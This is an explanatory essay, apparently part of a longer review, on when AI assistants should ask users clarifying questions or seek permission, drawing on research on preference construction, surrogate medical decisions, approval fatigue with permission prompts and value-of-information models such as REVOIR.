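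The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tested 13 possible objections to the reversals, including the idea that participants behaved oddly because psychologists were running the experiment, and still found them. Other researchers eventually eliminated the reversals in experimental markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. This suggests that practice with real consequences can make preferences more consistent. Slovic also expects people to construct preferences mainly when options are important, complex or unfamiliar, such as jobs and surgical treatments. A frequent flyer, by contrast, probably knows whether she likes an aisle seat, regardless of how she is asked.

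A user's preference between the Lisbon flights may be less settled. If the assistant asks how much extra they would pay to avoid the stopover, they might say €100, which implies the €90 flight, since the direct one costs €150 more. But the same user might choose the direct flight when shown both side by side. Neither answer is obviously a mistake. Showing both flights is the better approach because it presents the decision the user actually faces and doesn't require them to put a price on six hours.

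A question about something the user has never experienced is even harder to answer, because the user has to predict. Eyal and colleagues cite an experiment by Gilbert and colleagues (2009) in which people predicted how they would feel during an event. Some learned details of the event, while others learned only how another person had felt about it. People expected the details to be more useful, but the other person's report led to more accurate predictions. So if a traveller has never had a long stopover in Madrid, reviews by people who have could be better evidence than the traveller's own guess. The reviews would help less if the traveller had unusual tastes.

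### Behaviour can mislead too

An assistant could instead rely on what people do. Economists call a preference inferred from choices a revealed preference, and one that a person reports a stated preference. But, as explained earlier, different preferences can produce the same behaviour. People also do things they would rather not do.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping the host will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it might have been right.

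Their mathematical model applies this to someone looking at posts or videos online. It divides the user into an impulsive "system 1" and a "system 2" that thinks ahead. After each video, system 1 wants another with probability p, in which case the user watches it without thinking. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 has a limited appetite, and after each video it still wants more with probability q.

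Until system 2 has had enough, a video is worth v to it on average. Every video also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have done with the time. If the user visits at all, the averages are:

Videos watched = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

Net benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

In both formulas, the first part covers the time when system 2 wants to watch, and the second part covers the time when system 2 wants to stop but system 1 keeps watching. System 2 also decides whether to visit, and stays away if it expects the net benefit to be negative.

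Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9. The table shows what happens as the videos become harder to resist.

| Chance that system 1 wants another video (p) | Average videos watched | Average net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 10/11, or about 0.91 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A platform that changes only p and tries to maximize viewing will settle on 20 videos, where the user gets no net benefit from visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the net benefit falls to zero whatever the other numbers are, as long as the user would visit when p is zero. But a platform could also reach 20 videos by making the videos more rewarding. With p at zero and q raised to 0.95, the user watches 20 on average and gets a net benefit of 20. The platform can't tell from session length alone which of these has happened.

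The platform's goal in this model is to make its users happy, so the bad result comes entirely from treating behaviour as preference. An assistant could make the same mistake if it learned a user's tastes from late-night purchases. Some behaviour is more informative, though. In the model, users who stop visiting altogether use system 2 to make that decision.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that system 2's wishes are the real ones, which the model cannot show. Many people would agree about potato chips, but it is less clear that someone who impulsively books a weekend away has acted against their true preferences.

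Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared what Twitter users said they preferred with how they behaved on the site in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Twitter's algorithm ranked posts by how likely users were to engage with them, for example by clicking or replying. This ranking amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to the other political side, compared with a feed that showed the newest posts first. Users said these posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm selected.

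Milli and colleagues also explored ranking posts by users' stated preferences. This reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but may have favoured posts that reinforced what users already believed. They recommend balancing what users say with what they do. When the two conflict, an assistant has a reason to ask why. For example, a user who says they hate stopovers but keeps booking them may have an employer that limits fares.

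### When the person cannot answer

If an assistant could predict a user's answer better than the user could give it, whether it should still ask would depend on who has the authority to decide, not on accuracy. Authority and accuracy can be separated in medicine, because doctors sometimes have to treat patients who are unconscious or too ill to decide for themselves.

When a patient can't make a medical decision, a relative or another representative often tries to make the choice the patient would have made, a standard called substituted judgment. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations and their representatives predicted the answers. The predictions were right about 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen the representative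 or when the two had discussed treatment preferences.

Eyal and colleagues found that asking improved predictions only for the statements that couples had discussed, which may explain why their finding seems to conflict with the result about earlier discussions. A general conversation about not wanting to be kept alive by machines may not settle whether someone would accept a ventilator for a week with a good chance of recovery. Many of the patients had also never experienced the situations they were asked about, so some may have formed their preferences as they answered. The 68% measures agreement with those answers, which could differ from what the patients would have wanted when the time came.

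*Use of a Patient Preference Predictor to Help Make Medical Decisions for Incapacitated Patients* (Rid and Wendler, 2014) proposes that researchers survey many people about the treatments they would want if they could no longer decide, and record characteristics such as age and religion. A computer would then use a patient's characteristics to estimate how likely the patient is to want each treatment. The family could take this estimate into account, which might also make a painful decision less of a burden.

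In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp and colleagues (2024) proposed using a language model to predict which treatment a patient would want. Developers would train the model further on the patient's own emails, social media posts and records of past treatment decisions. The prediction would then reflect what this patient had written and chosen, not just what similar people tend to want. It may not be accurate, though. Digital twins have predicted people poorly on subjects that their data did not cover, and most people's data would contain little about treatments such as ventilators.

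Some critics object even to an accurate predictor. Suppose it predicts that a patient would refuse a certain treatment, based on the fact that 80% of women of her age and religion would. Even if she would have refused it for her own reasons, she might resent a decision based on what other women want. *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence* (Sharadin, 2018) connects this objection to courts' reluctance to hold someone liable based on statistics alone.

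The personalized version partly addresses this objection, since it uses evidence from the patient's own life. But it raises privacy concerns. Someone who wrote frankly to a friend about an illness did not necessarily agree to let a hospital train a model on the message.

Another objection is that autonomy means making one's own choices, and even an accurate prediction isn't a choice the patient made. The obvious reply is that an unconscious patient can't choose under any method, including when her daughter guesses for her. If someone has to guess, a more accurate guess at least makes it more likely that the patient gets the treatment she would have wanted. Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler (2022), in *Autonomy-based criticisms of the patient preference predictor*, review the objections based on autonomy and conclude that they give no reason to reject the predictor.

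This reply is convincing for patients who have left no instructions, but others may have said how they want the decision made. A patient who says "let my daughter decide" may know that her daughter will sometimes guess wrong, and may still prefer that to a more accurate computer. Her instruction gives the daughter authority that doesn't depend on her accuracy, so a hospital that overrode the daughter because its software was more accurate would be ignoring the patient's own decision.

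The reply also depends on the patient being unable to speak. Rid and Wendler proposed their predictor only for people who can't decide for themselves. If the patient wakes up and can understand the options, the doctor has to ask her, even if the predictor has been right about 99% of earlier patients.

### Asking for information and asking for permission

An assistant's users can nearly always speak for themselves, so the assistant has to decide which questions it could replace with a good guess. One test is to suppose that it already knows what the user would answer. If it would then have no reason to ask, the question seeks only information. "Do you want an aisle seat?" is usually a question of this kind, and an assistant that has seen the user choose an aisle seat 30 times can skip it. If the assistant should ask anyway, the question seeks permission. For example, a neighbour who takes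 your car without asking has done something wrong even if you would have said yes.

An AI assistant usually needs permission to spend a user's money, even if it correctly predicts that the user would choose a €240 flight. If it asks which flight the user prefers and they answer "the direct one," they have not yet told it to buy the ticket. They may want to check the dates with a colleague first. Ten approved bookings are good evidence that the user would approve another, but they do not authorize the assistant to make it.

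Users can give permission in advance, for example by saying "Book anything under €250 that gets me there before noon." This authorizes the assistant to infer which flight the user would prefer within those limits. The assistant still has to interpret the limits and should be careful not to stretch them. Permission to spend €250 on a flight does not obviously cover €60 for a suitcase, even if the assistant is confident that the user will bring one.

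The same distinction applies to disclosing information. Suppose the assistant has learned from the user's email that the trip is for a funeral, and the airline offers a lower fare to bereaved passengers. The user almost certainly wants to pay less, but to get the discount the assistant would have to tell the airline about the death, which the user may not want to share. Unlike a purchase, which can be refunded, the disclosure can't be undone. The assistant should therefore explain what it would disclose, to whom and for what benefit, and ask permission.

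The way a question is asked can shape the answer, and this can make a person's consent a weaker justification for acting on it. Slovic describes an argument by the philosopher Douglas MacLean about informed consent in medicine. If patients construct their preferences while a doctor explains the options, the doctor is helping to create the preference that is supposed to guide the treatment. MacLean offers no simple rule, but he argues that doctors should be aware of this influence and avoid dominating the patient, which requires more of a conversation than doctors and patients usually have.

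An assistant has the same kind of influence. Asking "Shall I secure the faster flight before the price goes up?" pushes the user towards yes. It would be fairer to say that the direct flight costs €240 and can't be refunded, and that the alternative costs €90 but takes six hours longer, and then ask which the user prefers. No wording is perfectly neutral, but a user who knows the price, the alternative and what can't be undone has a better basis for giving permission.

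The user has the authority to decide, even when they may be wrong. For example, a user may insist on a cheap ticket for a nine-hour journey when the assistant has good evidence that they will regret it, perhaps because they complained about their last three trips of that length. The assistant can mention those complaints, but if the user still wants the ticket, the assistant should book it.

The choice is harder when a user's instructions conflict over time. Suppose a user told the assistant in January never to let them spend more than €150 on a flight, and now asks for one that costs €240. Kleinberg and colleagues' model gives priority to the self that thinks ahead, which might suggest enforcing the January rule. But the assistant can't tell from the request whether the user is giving in to an impulse or has to reach a funeral by noon. It can remind the user of the rule and ask whether to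 make an exception.

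## What do questions cost the person who must answer them?

An assistant can ask about the January rule in one line, but the user has to read it, remember why they set the rule, and reply. User burden is the time, attention, effort and disclosure required to answer an assistant's questions. Zhao and Epley found that people overestimate the trouble a small favour causes, but an assistant can ask dozens of questions a day, so even small amounts of trouble add up.

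*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) separates three costs in a mathematical model of several agents working for one person. Notifying the person has a cost even if they never reply, answering takes their time, and each task costs more the longer it stays unfinished. Suppose an assistant asks at nine o'clock which Lisbon flight the user prefers. The user is writing a report and notices the alert right away, but doesn't tap "direct" until noon. Answering took five seconds, but the alert broke their concentration and the booking waited three hours, during which the fare could have risen.

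### Answering, interruption and delay

Responding often takes people little time. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) gives figures for CowPilot, an agent that works in a web browser and lets the user intervene. On standard tasks, users spent an average of 23.9 seconds intervening, while the agent worked for 93.1 seconds. But users were neutral on whether they had finished faster than they would have alone, perhaps because they also had to watch the agent in case they needed to step in.

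Better questions can save time even if each one takes longer to answer. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, 76 people described a picture for an assistant to recreate, then answered its questions one at a time for as long as they liked. They used two versions of the assistant, one trained to ask more useful questions. With the trained version, they answered an average of 2.81 questions per picture instead of 4.90, finished in 440 seconds instead of 534, and got closer to the original picture. However, they read and wrote more, about 267 words per picture instead of 195.

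A question can disrupt someone's work for far longer than it takes to answer. *Souffleur* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that people often take many minutes to return to a task after an alert. They complete interrupted work faster, but with more stress and effort. One explanation is that a goal fades from memory while the person attends to something else, so they have to recall what they were doing.

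Even the possibility of a question can be a burden. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a technology company who used agents daily. The participants couldn't predict how long a task would take. One said it could be "within five seconds, or like an hour". Ten often watched the agent in case it made a mistake, which felt like wasted time. Eleven switched to other work, and seven mentioned using their phone or social media. Someone who turns to something else still has to keep track of the agent, because it may finish, get stuck or need an answer at any moment.

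An agent can reduce the delay by working on whatever doesn't depend on the answer. In Wang and colleagues' model, it can also keep looking for the answer itself and withdraw the question if it succeeds. But when several agents work for the same person, a question that one agent could have settled alone may delay the person's reply to another agent that needs one.

### When people stop answering

People will answer quite a few questions if they see a purpose. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), people looking for a product answered between 11 and 21 questions on average. Most continued until they reached the product, but some gave up because they were tired or the questions seemed irrelevant. Between 12% and 17% of the answers contradicted the product's description, so a long series of questions can leave an assistant with several wrong answers.

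Participants were less patient in the picture experiment, where they could answer up to 15 questions but typically stopped after three. In *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025), 11 of 30 interviews ended early. Patients stopped two because the interviews had lasted over an hour, but the agent ended seven after wrongly detecting a request to stop.

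One participant in those interviews complained of "some repetitive questions". Such comments show that repetition annoys people, but not how much. If a user has already written "I have a meeting there at two" and the assistant asks when they need to arrive, the user spends a few seconds replying and also has reason to doubt that the assistant has used anything else they told it.

Studies of clarifying questions usually record time, effort and satisfaction rather than disclosure, which is harder to measure. An assistant that asks why the user must land before noon may force them to mention a funeral or invent an excuse. It could instead ask for the latest acceptable arrival time, which is all it needs to choose a flight. Disclosure may also bother people less when they are answering a machine rather than a person. One participant in the dementia interviews liked not feeling the pressure of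 answering a human interviewer.

### Good and bad questions in search

In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues tested how the quality of questions affects people using a search engine. Their 89 participants carried out tasks such as finding information for a trip to Bellevue, Washington. Some saw no clarifying questions, while others saw questions above the search results with up to five clickable answers. For the Bellevue task, a high-quality question was which Bellevue they were interested in, and a low-quality one was what they would like to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York.

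| Questions shown | Satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | Time per task, in seconds | Relevant pages found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 67 | 1.86 |
| Only low-quality | 3.00 | 69 | 2.17 |
| Only high-quality | 3.65 | 90 | 2.96 |
| One at every step, of varying quality | 3.17 to 3.32 | 102 to 109 | 2.19 to 2.47 |

Good questions took extra time, but people who saw only good ones still found relevant pages faster, at about 2.0 a minute compared with 1.7 for those who saw no questions. A question at every step lowered the rate to between 1.2 and 1.4.

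When people saw only low-quality questions, they were less satisfied but still found slightly more than with no questions. They performed worse when they saw a mix of good and bad questions. After a good question, people found an average of 0.65 relevant pages if the previous question had also been good, but only 0.32 if the previous one had been bad.

The paper does not mark any of these differences as statistically significant, and the tasks covered only four topics. A larger study, Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues' *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (2023), supports the main pattern. High-quality questions improved performance and satisfaction, while low-quality and even mid-quality ones did harm. A search engine that has no good question may therefore do better not to ask one.

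### Less checking after a question

A good question can have a drawback that the user doesn't notice. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock. The assistant first asked half of them two questions with two possible answers each, for example whether they would install the lock themselves. Everyone then received three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement. The assistant might suggest a lock they could install themselves but that would take two weeks to arrive, when the instructions said to have it installed within one.

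| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

Participants said the questions did not take much effort to answer, rating the effort at 2.8 out of 7. They felt better understood and felt less need to double-check. They were also more likely to accept a faulty recommendation if the fault concerned something the assistant had asked about (60%) than if it concerned something else (43%).

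Zheng and colleagues suggest that people feel a topic is settled once the assistant has asked about it and followed their answer. But the questions also made the recommendations fit people's preferences better, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of a better fit. Participants also didn't have to use the lock they chose, and people may check more carefully when they do. In the Lisbon booking, a similar mistake would be accepting a direct flight on the wrong Friday. The user asked for "direct", sees "direct" on the ticket, and doesn't check the date.

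### Approving without reading

Users can also become habituated to permission requests, meaning that they pay less attention to them as they recur. If the first 30 requests are harmless, the user learns that reading them is a waste of time, and may approve a harmful 31st without reading it because it looks the same.

In a three-week field experiment, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018, *Tuning out security warnings*) found that users heeded repeated permission warnings much less by the end. The decline was much slower among users whose warnings changed in appearance, and those warnings kept most of their effect. The review *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* cites an experiment in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures.

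People who get used to harmless notifications can start ignoring serious warnings too. *The Fog of Warnings* found this effect in three experiments, even when people could consciously tell the two apart. Making warnings look or work differently reduced the effect.

Coding agents often ask for permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But they reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, which suggests that they consider plans more carefully than single commands.

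Anthropic also hired a research vendor to run a test with 1,053 professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The company published these results to justify replacing most prompts with that check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also weren't protecting their own files, which may have made them less careful than real users. Smaller studies have had similar results, though. Before the experiment in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 said they clicked "Always Allow" just to get rid of them.

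More prompts can therefore give the user less control. Suppose an agent runs 60 commands in a session, ten of which could do serious damage. If it asks only about those ten, the user has seen few prompts before each one and might refuse a dangerous command about 17% of the time. If it asks about all 60, the user makes 50 more decisions, and the chance of refusing a dangerous command that comes last may be nearer 5%.

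Many people respond by switching the prompts off, which removes their control. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had allowed every action without a prompt, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but can run any code in the file.

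A habitual click is also poor evidence of what the user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. An assistant that learns from such clicks could conclude that the user likes a kind of purchase when they have never read the details.

### Who finds questions hardest to answer

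A question is a greater burden when the user lacks the knowledge to answer it. In the dementia interviews, one participant objected that the agent asked about "activities of daily living" without explaining the term. Pu and colleagues interviewed someone with no technical background who couldn't judge what the agent was doing, so they simply trusted it. Asking such users to approve a command adds almost no protection.

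The assistant can often put the question in terms of consequences that the user understands. Many travellers don't know what "Do you accept a self-transfer in Madrid?" means. The assistant could explain that the journey uses two separate tickets, and that if the first flight is late, the user may have to buy a new ticket for the second. The explanation takes longer to read, but it lets the user answer without looking anything up.

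People working in a second language face a different problem, and we can learn little about them from the main experiments. Zheng and colleagues recruited only people whose first language was English, and the picture experiment had the same restriction. In the search study, 82 of the 89 participants were native speakers.

In the picture experiment, the trained assistant saved participants about 94 seconds per picture but added about 72 words of conversation. Roughly, the saving would disappear for a second-language user who needed an extra 1.3 seconds for every word read or written. Typing an answer in an unfamiliar language could easily take that much longer per word, so fewer but wordier questions might help native speakers and slow other people down.

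### Making questions cheaper to answer

Asking several questions together reduces the number of interruptions. Suppose a user needs two minutes to get back to work after an alert and ten seconds to answer each question. Three separate alerts then take six and a half minutes, while one alert with three questions takes two and a half. This advantage disappears if the user is already talking to the assistant, because they have no task to return to. Asking one question at a time then lets the assistant use each answer to choose the next question and the user stop whenever they like. One participant in the dementia interviews wanted the agent to break up messages that contained two or three questions. None of these experiments directly compared asking questions together with asking them one at a time.

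Multiple-choice questions spare the user from composing an answer. The two-option questions in Zheng and colleagues' experiment stated a benefit and a drawback of each option, and participants rated their usefulness at about 8 out of 10. But a list can leave out what the user wants. The better assistant in the picture experiment asked fewer yes-or-no questions and got longer answers, which may be why it needed fewer answers. A short list that also lets the user write a different answer would combine the two approaches, but it would still draw attention to the listed options.

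A stated default takes even less effort from the user, who can accept it by doing nothing. For the same reason, it can steer them. *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) treats a preselected answer as a design nudge, and describes an experiment in which some websites preselected "Do Not Agree" to tracking. A website can just as easily preselect the opposite. If the Lisbon assistant writes "I'll book the direct flight unless you object", a user without a settled preference may let it spend €150 more than if it had proposed the cheaper flight.

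When a system remembers a user's answers, the user doesn't have to repeat them. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a robot system, Thea, that stores settled answers as standing preferences. The design alone doesn't show whether users benefit, and Lu and colleagues found that language models often apply stored preferences where they don't fit. Standing permissions can also go out of date, like the January spending limit.

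Narrower permissions limit the damage an agent can do. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a tool called ConLeash, in which "Always Allow" covers only a defined range of actions, such as sending email to addresses at one company. Participants chose "Always Allow" more often than they did with ordinary prompts, but each grant gave the agent less freedom. Developers can also run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off area where its mistakes can't reach other files. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. The paper also describes agents that ask people to approve a whole plan instead of every step.

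The cost of a question also depends on when it is asked. *Souffleur* reviews research that found people resume a task sooner if they are warned before an interruption and can rehearse what they were doing. Pu and colleagues built Sidecar for people to use while they are already waiting. It is a panel beside the main conversation that shows decisions the agent has made without asking and suggests alternatives, but doesn't require a reply. When 16 people used an agent with and without Sidecar, they felt less distracted with it and noticed details missing from their own instructions.

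But they also reported a higher mental workload, partly because they had to work out how the suggestions related to the agent's task. Suggestions about the agent's next steps worked better than ones about much later steps. While an assistant searches for flights to Lisbon, for example, the panel could show a question about whether price or travel time matters more, but a question about restaurants could wait until the user has a ticket.

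## When is a question worth asking?

A question is worth asking when the assistant expects the answer to improve the result enough to justify the time and effort the user spends on it. Decision theorists call this expected improvement the value of information. *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* by Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and *Information Value Theory* by Howard (1966) are two early works on it. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) applied the same reasoning to a software assistant, and researchers now use it with language models.

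### What an answer is worth

Suppose the Lisbon assistant is 70% sure that price matters more to the user than time. A right booking is worth 10 points and a wrong one 0. These invented points stand for everything the user gains or loses, including money, time and annoyance. If the assistant books the cheap flight now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 = 7 points. If it asks and the user's answer is fully reliable, it will book the right flight and get 10. The answer is worth 3 points, so the assistant should ask if being asked takes away less than 3 points from the user.

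Value of the answer = expected result of acting after the answer − expected result of acting now

Ask if the value of the answer > the cost of asking

The table shows how the value changes with the assistant's confidence, the harm done by a wrong booking and the reliability of the answer.

| Confidence that price matters more | Points for a wrong booking | Reliability of the answer | Acting now | Acting after the answer | Value of the answer |
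|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 100% | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| 95% | 0 | 100% | 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 70% | −20 | 100% | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 95% | −20 | 100% | 8.5 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 70% | 0 | 90% | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| 95% | 0 | 90% | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0 |

In the third row, a wrong booking loses the user 20 points, perhaps because they miss a meeting. Acting now yields only 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point, so the same answer is worth three times as much as in the first row.

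In the last row, the answer is worth nothing because it can't change the assistant's decision. Out of 100 such users, 95 care more about price, but on average 9.5 of them will wrongly say "time". Only 4.5 users will say "time" and mean it, so even after hearing "time", the assistant would do better on average to book the cheap flight. But the user has the authority to decide, so an assistant that gets this surprising answer should confirm it, not ignore it.

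To value a question with several possible answers, an assistant works out the best action after each answer and weights the results by how likely each answer is. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for language models in which the assistant does this for several candidate questions and subtracts a penalty for asking. The assistant asks the question with the highest remaining value, then repeats the calculation with what it has learned. It acts once no question is worth the penalty.

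None of the values in the table is negative. This holds in general because the assistant can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. *Sequential Decisions*, a set of slides on decision theory, calls it a basic theorem that waiting for free evidence is strictly better if the evidence might change the decision. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove a version for assistants, assuming that the question changes only what the assistant knows. That assumption fails if, for example, a fare rises while the user is thinking. The assistant also has to interpret the answer correctly. In Sikes and Sreedharan's planning puzzles, one model did worse after asking than when it guessed.

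The value of a question can also change during a task, for example when a search leaves only one suitable flight. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) notes that theories of this kind all predict that timing matters.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Horvitz's assistant, LookOut, worked with Microsoft's email and calendar program. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something, based on about 1,000 example messages and the user's observed behavior. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

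Here is how such an assistant can choose, with invented numbers. Opening the calendar is worth 10 points if the user wants it and 0 if they don't. Doing nothing is worth 0 if they want it and 10 if they don't. Asking is worth 8 in both cases, because it leads to the right result but interrupts the user. If the probability that the user wants the calendar is p, the expected results are:

Open the calendar = 10 × p

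Do nothing = 10 × (1 − p)

Ask = 8

Asking is best when p is between 20% and 80%. Below that range the assistant should do nothing, and above it the assistant should open the calendar. If the user is busy and asking is worth only 6, the range shrinks to between 40% and 60%.

Horvitz points out that these boundaries depend on the situation. An unwanted calendar is more annoying to someone concentrating on another task, so the assistant should be surer before opening it. A user in a hurry loses more if the assistant fails to help, so it should act even when it is less sure that the user wants help. LookOut also waited before offering help, and waited longer after a long email, based on data about how long people read before they wanted to schedule anything.

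### Why a fixed level of confidence isn't enough

In a simpler design, the assistant would ask whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level, such as 90%. In the Lisbon example, 90% is the right level if a question deducts 1 point and a wrong booking scores 0. But if a wrong booking scores −20, the assistant should ask until it is about 97% sure.

In *CLAIM*, Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026) use a fixed uncertainty threshold to help decide which requests need a clarifying question. Several language models answer the same request, and a program groups answers that mean the same thing. It then calculates the entropy of the groups, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread, and flags the request if the entropy is 0.45 or more. A 70–30 split is above the threshold and a 95–5 split is below it, however serious a mistake would be. They acknowledge that an assistant can answer some high-entropy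 requests by making reasonable assumptions, so they have another model judge whether the request is missing critical information and an additional model settle disagreements. They use the results to train a single model that decides on its own.

Dong and colleagues compared models that ask questions until they reach a fixed level of confidence with models that calculate the value of each question. In one test, a model played a guessing game in which identifying an animal was worth 1 point and diagnosing a patient's illness was worth 10. In another, it saw five flights that a user had chosen and predicted which of three new ones they would prefer. The flights differed in eight ways, such as price and number of stops. Calculating the value matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task, model and penalty for asking, even though the researchers had picked the alternatives'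 best settings for each task and penalty. In an example with the same penalty per question in both games, the model that calculated value kept asking about an illness for several rounds after the model with a fixed confidence level had stopped.

The two exceptions came when the penalty for each question was high. In the guessing game, with a penalty of 0.05 points per question, the calculation scored 5.01 points and the best alternative scored 3.65. At 0.10, the calculation scored 1.38 and the best alternative scored 2.28. At 0.20, the calculation scored −0.96, while a model that asked nothing scored 0. An assistant that estimated the value of questions correctly would not, on average, do worse than one that never asks, so the model must have overestimated the value of its questions.

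### Acting and being corrected

So far, a wrong booking has been final. Suppose instead that the user can change it, but loses 1 point for the trouble of noticing the mistake and complaining. An assistant that is 70% sure and books the cheap flight now gets 10 points in 70% of cases and 9 in the other 30%, an average of 9.7. If answering a question also loses the user 1 point, asking first yields only 9. The assistant should book without asking, because every user would have to answer the question but only 30% would need to correct the booking. Asking would be worthwhile only if it lost the user less than 0.3 points.

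This result depends on users noticing mistakes. Someone who has never seen the direct flight may not realize that the €90 ticket was a mistake. If users notice only half of the wrong bookings, acting now yields 7 + 0.3 × (0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 0) = 8.35, and asking is better again. With these numbers, acting now is better only if users notice at least 74% of the mistakes.

An assistant can also make its mistakes easier to correct. Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly when the assistant is unsure. If LookOut couldn't work out a meeting's exact time, it showed the user the relevant week instead of guessing an hour. Even when it guessed wrong, the user was usually close to the right place in the calendar. A travel assistant could similarly hold a fare before paying, if the airline allows it. But an assistant may act without asking first only where it already has the user's permission,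 even if a mistake would be easy to correct.

### Information that changes nothing

Researchers often choose questions by information gain, which is how much a question reduces the assistant's uncertainty, measured in bits. A yes-or-no question gives one bit if both answers are equally likely, and less if one is more likely.

Suppose the assistant has no idea whether the user prefers a window or an aisle seat. Asking would give it one bit of information. But if the airline assigns seats at check-in, the assistant will buy the same ticket whatever the user says, so the answer is worth nothing to the booking. Asking about price and time gives only 0.88 bits, because the assistant is already 70% sure of the answer, yet it is worth 3 points. An assistant that tries to gain as much information as possible would ask about the seat instead.

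Information gain also doesn't reflect the stakes. The question about price and time gives 0.88 bits whether a wrong booking scores 0 or −20, but its value is 3 points in the first case and 9 in the second.

Even so, information gain can work well when it measures information that affects what the agent should do. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a model to ask questions on behalf of agents that handle requests from simulated shop and airline customers. They rewarded the model when a customer's answer raised the probability it gave to the customer's real goal. A question about seats would have earned a reward only if seats were part of that goal. The model's questions improved the agents' success rate by 3.7% and added only 0.3 steps on average. In these tasks, most details of the goal, such as which item to return,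 affect what the agent should do, so learning more about the goal usually helps.

### REVOIR

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant, REVOIR, calculates the value of both asking and acting. It needs no extra training, because a language model carries out each step:

1. **Belief.** The model lists possible intents and scores how well each fits the conversation.
2. **Value.** It proposes questions and simulates how a user with each intent would answer. After each simulated answer, it updates its scores and estimates how good its next action would be. If the user can make corrections, it simulates those as well.
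3. **Decision.** It asks if the best question has a higher value than acting now, after subtracting the costs. Otherwise it acts.

One test used ADAPT, a simulated kitchen with more than 230 objects. The assistant prepares a breakfast, such as an omelette, for a simulated user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the share of those preferences that the finished breakfast satisfies. All the methods in the table started from the same language model, Llama 3.1 70B. The ranges cover both users whose profiles the developers had used as training data or examples and users new to the system.

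| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 28–29% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned to ask questions | 43–44% | about 10 |
| Always ask | 51–52% | 22 |
| REVOIR, without examples | 50–52% | 2 |
| REVOIR, with example profiles of users | 56–59% | 2 |
| Told all the preferences | 66% | 0 |

With the example profiles, REVOIR satisfied more preferences than the fine-tuned model while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. The profiles probably helped it infer preferences it hadn't asked about, such as that someone who wants non-dairy milk may not want butter either. The 56% figure is a better guide to how it would do with a stranger than the 59%, which comes from users whose own profiles were among the examples.

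REVOIR's decision rule worked well only when its estimates of the user's preferences were good enough. The results in the table come from a version that keeps a separate probability for each preference. Another version, which compared complete sets of preferences, also asked roughly two questions but satisfied only 33–36% of preferences without examples, about the same as Llama when it chose when to ask.

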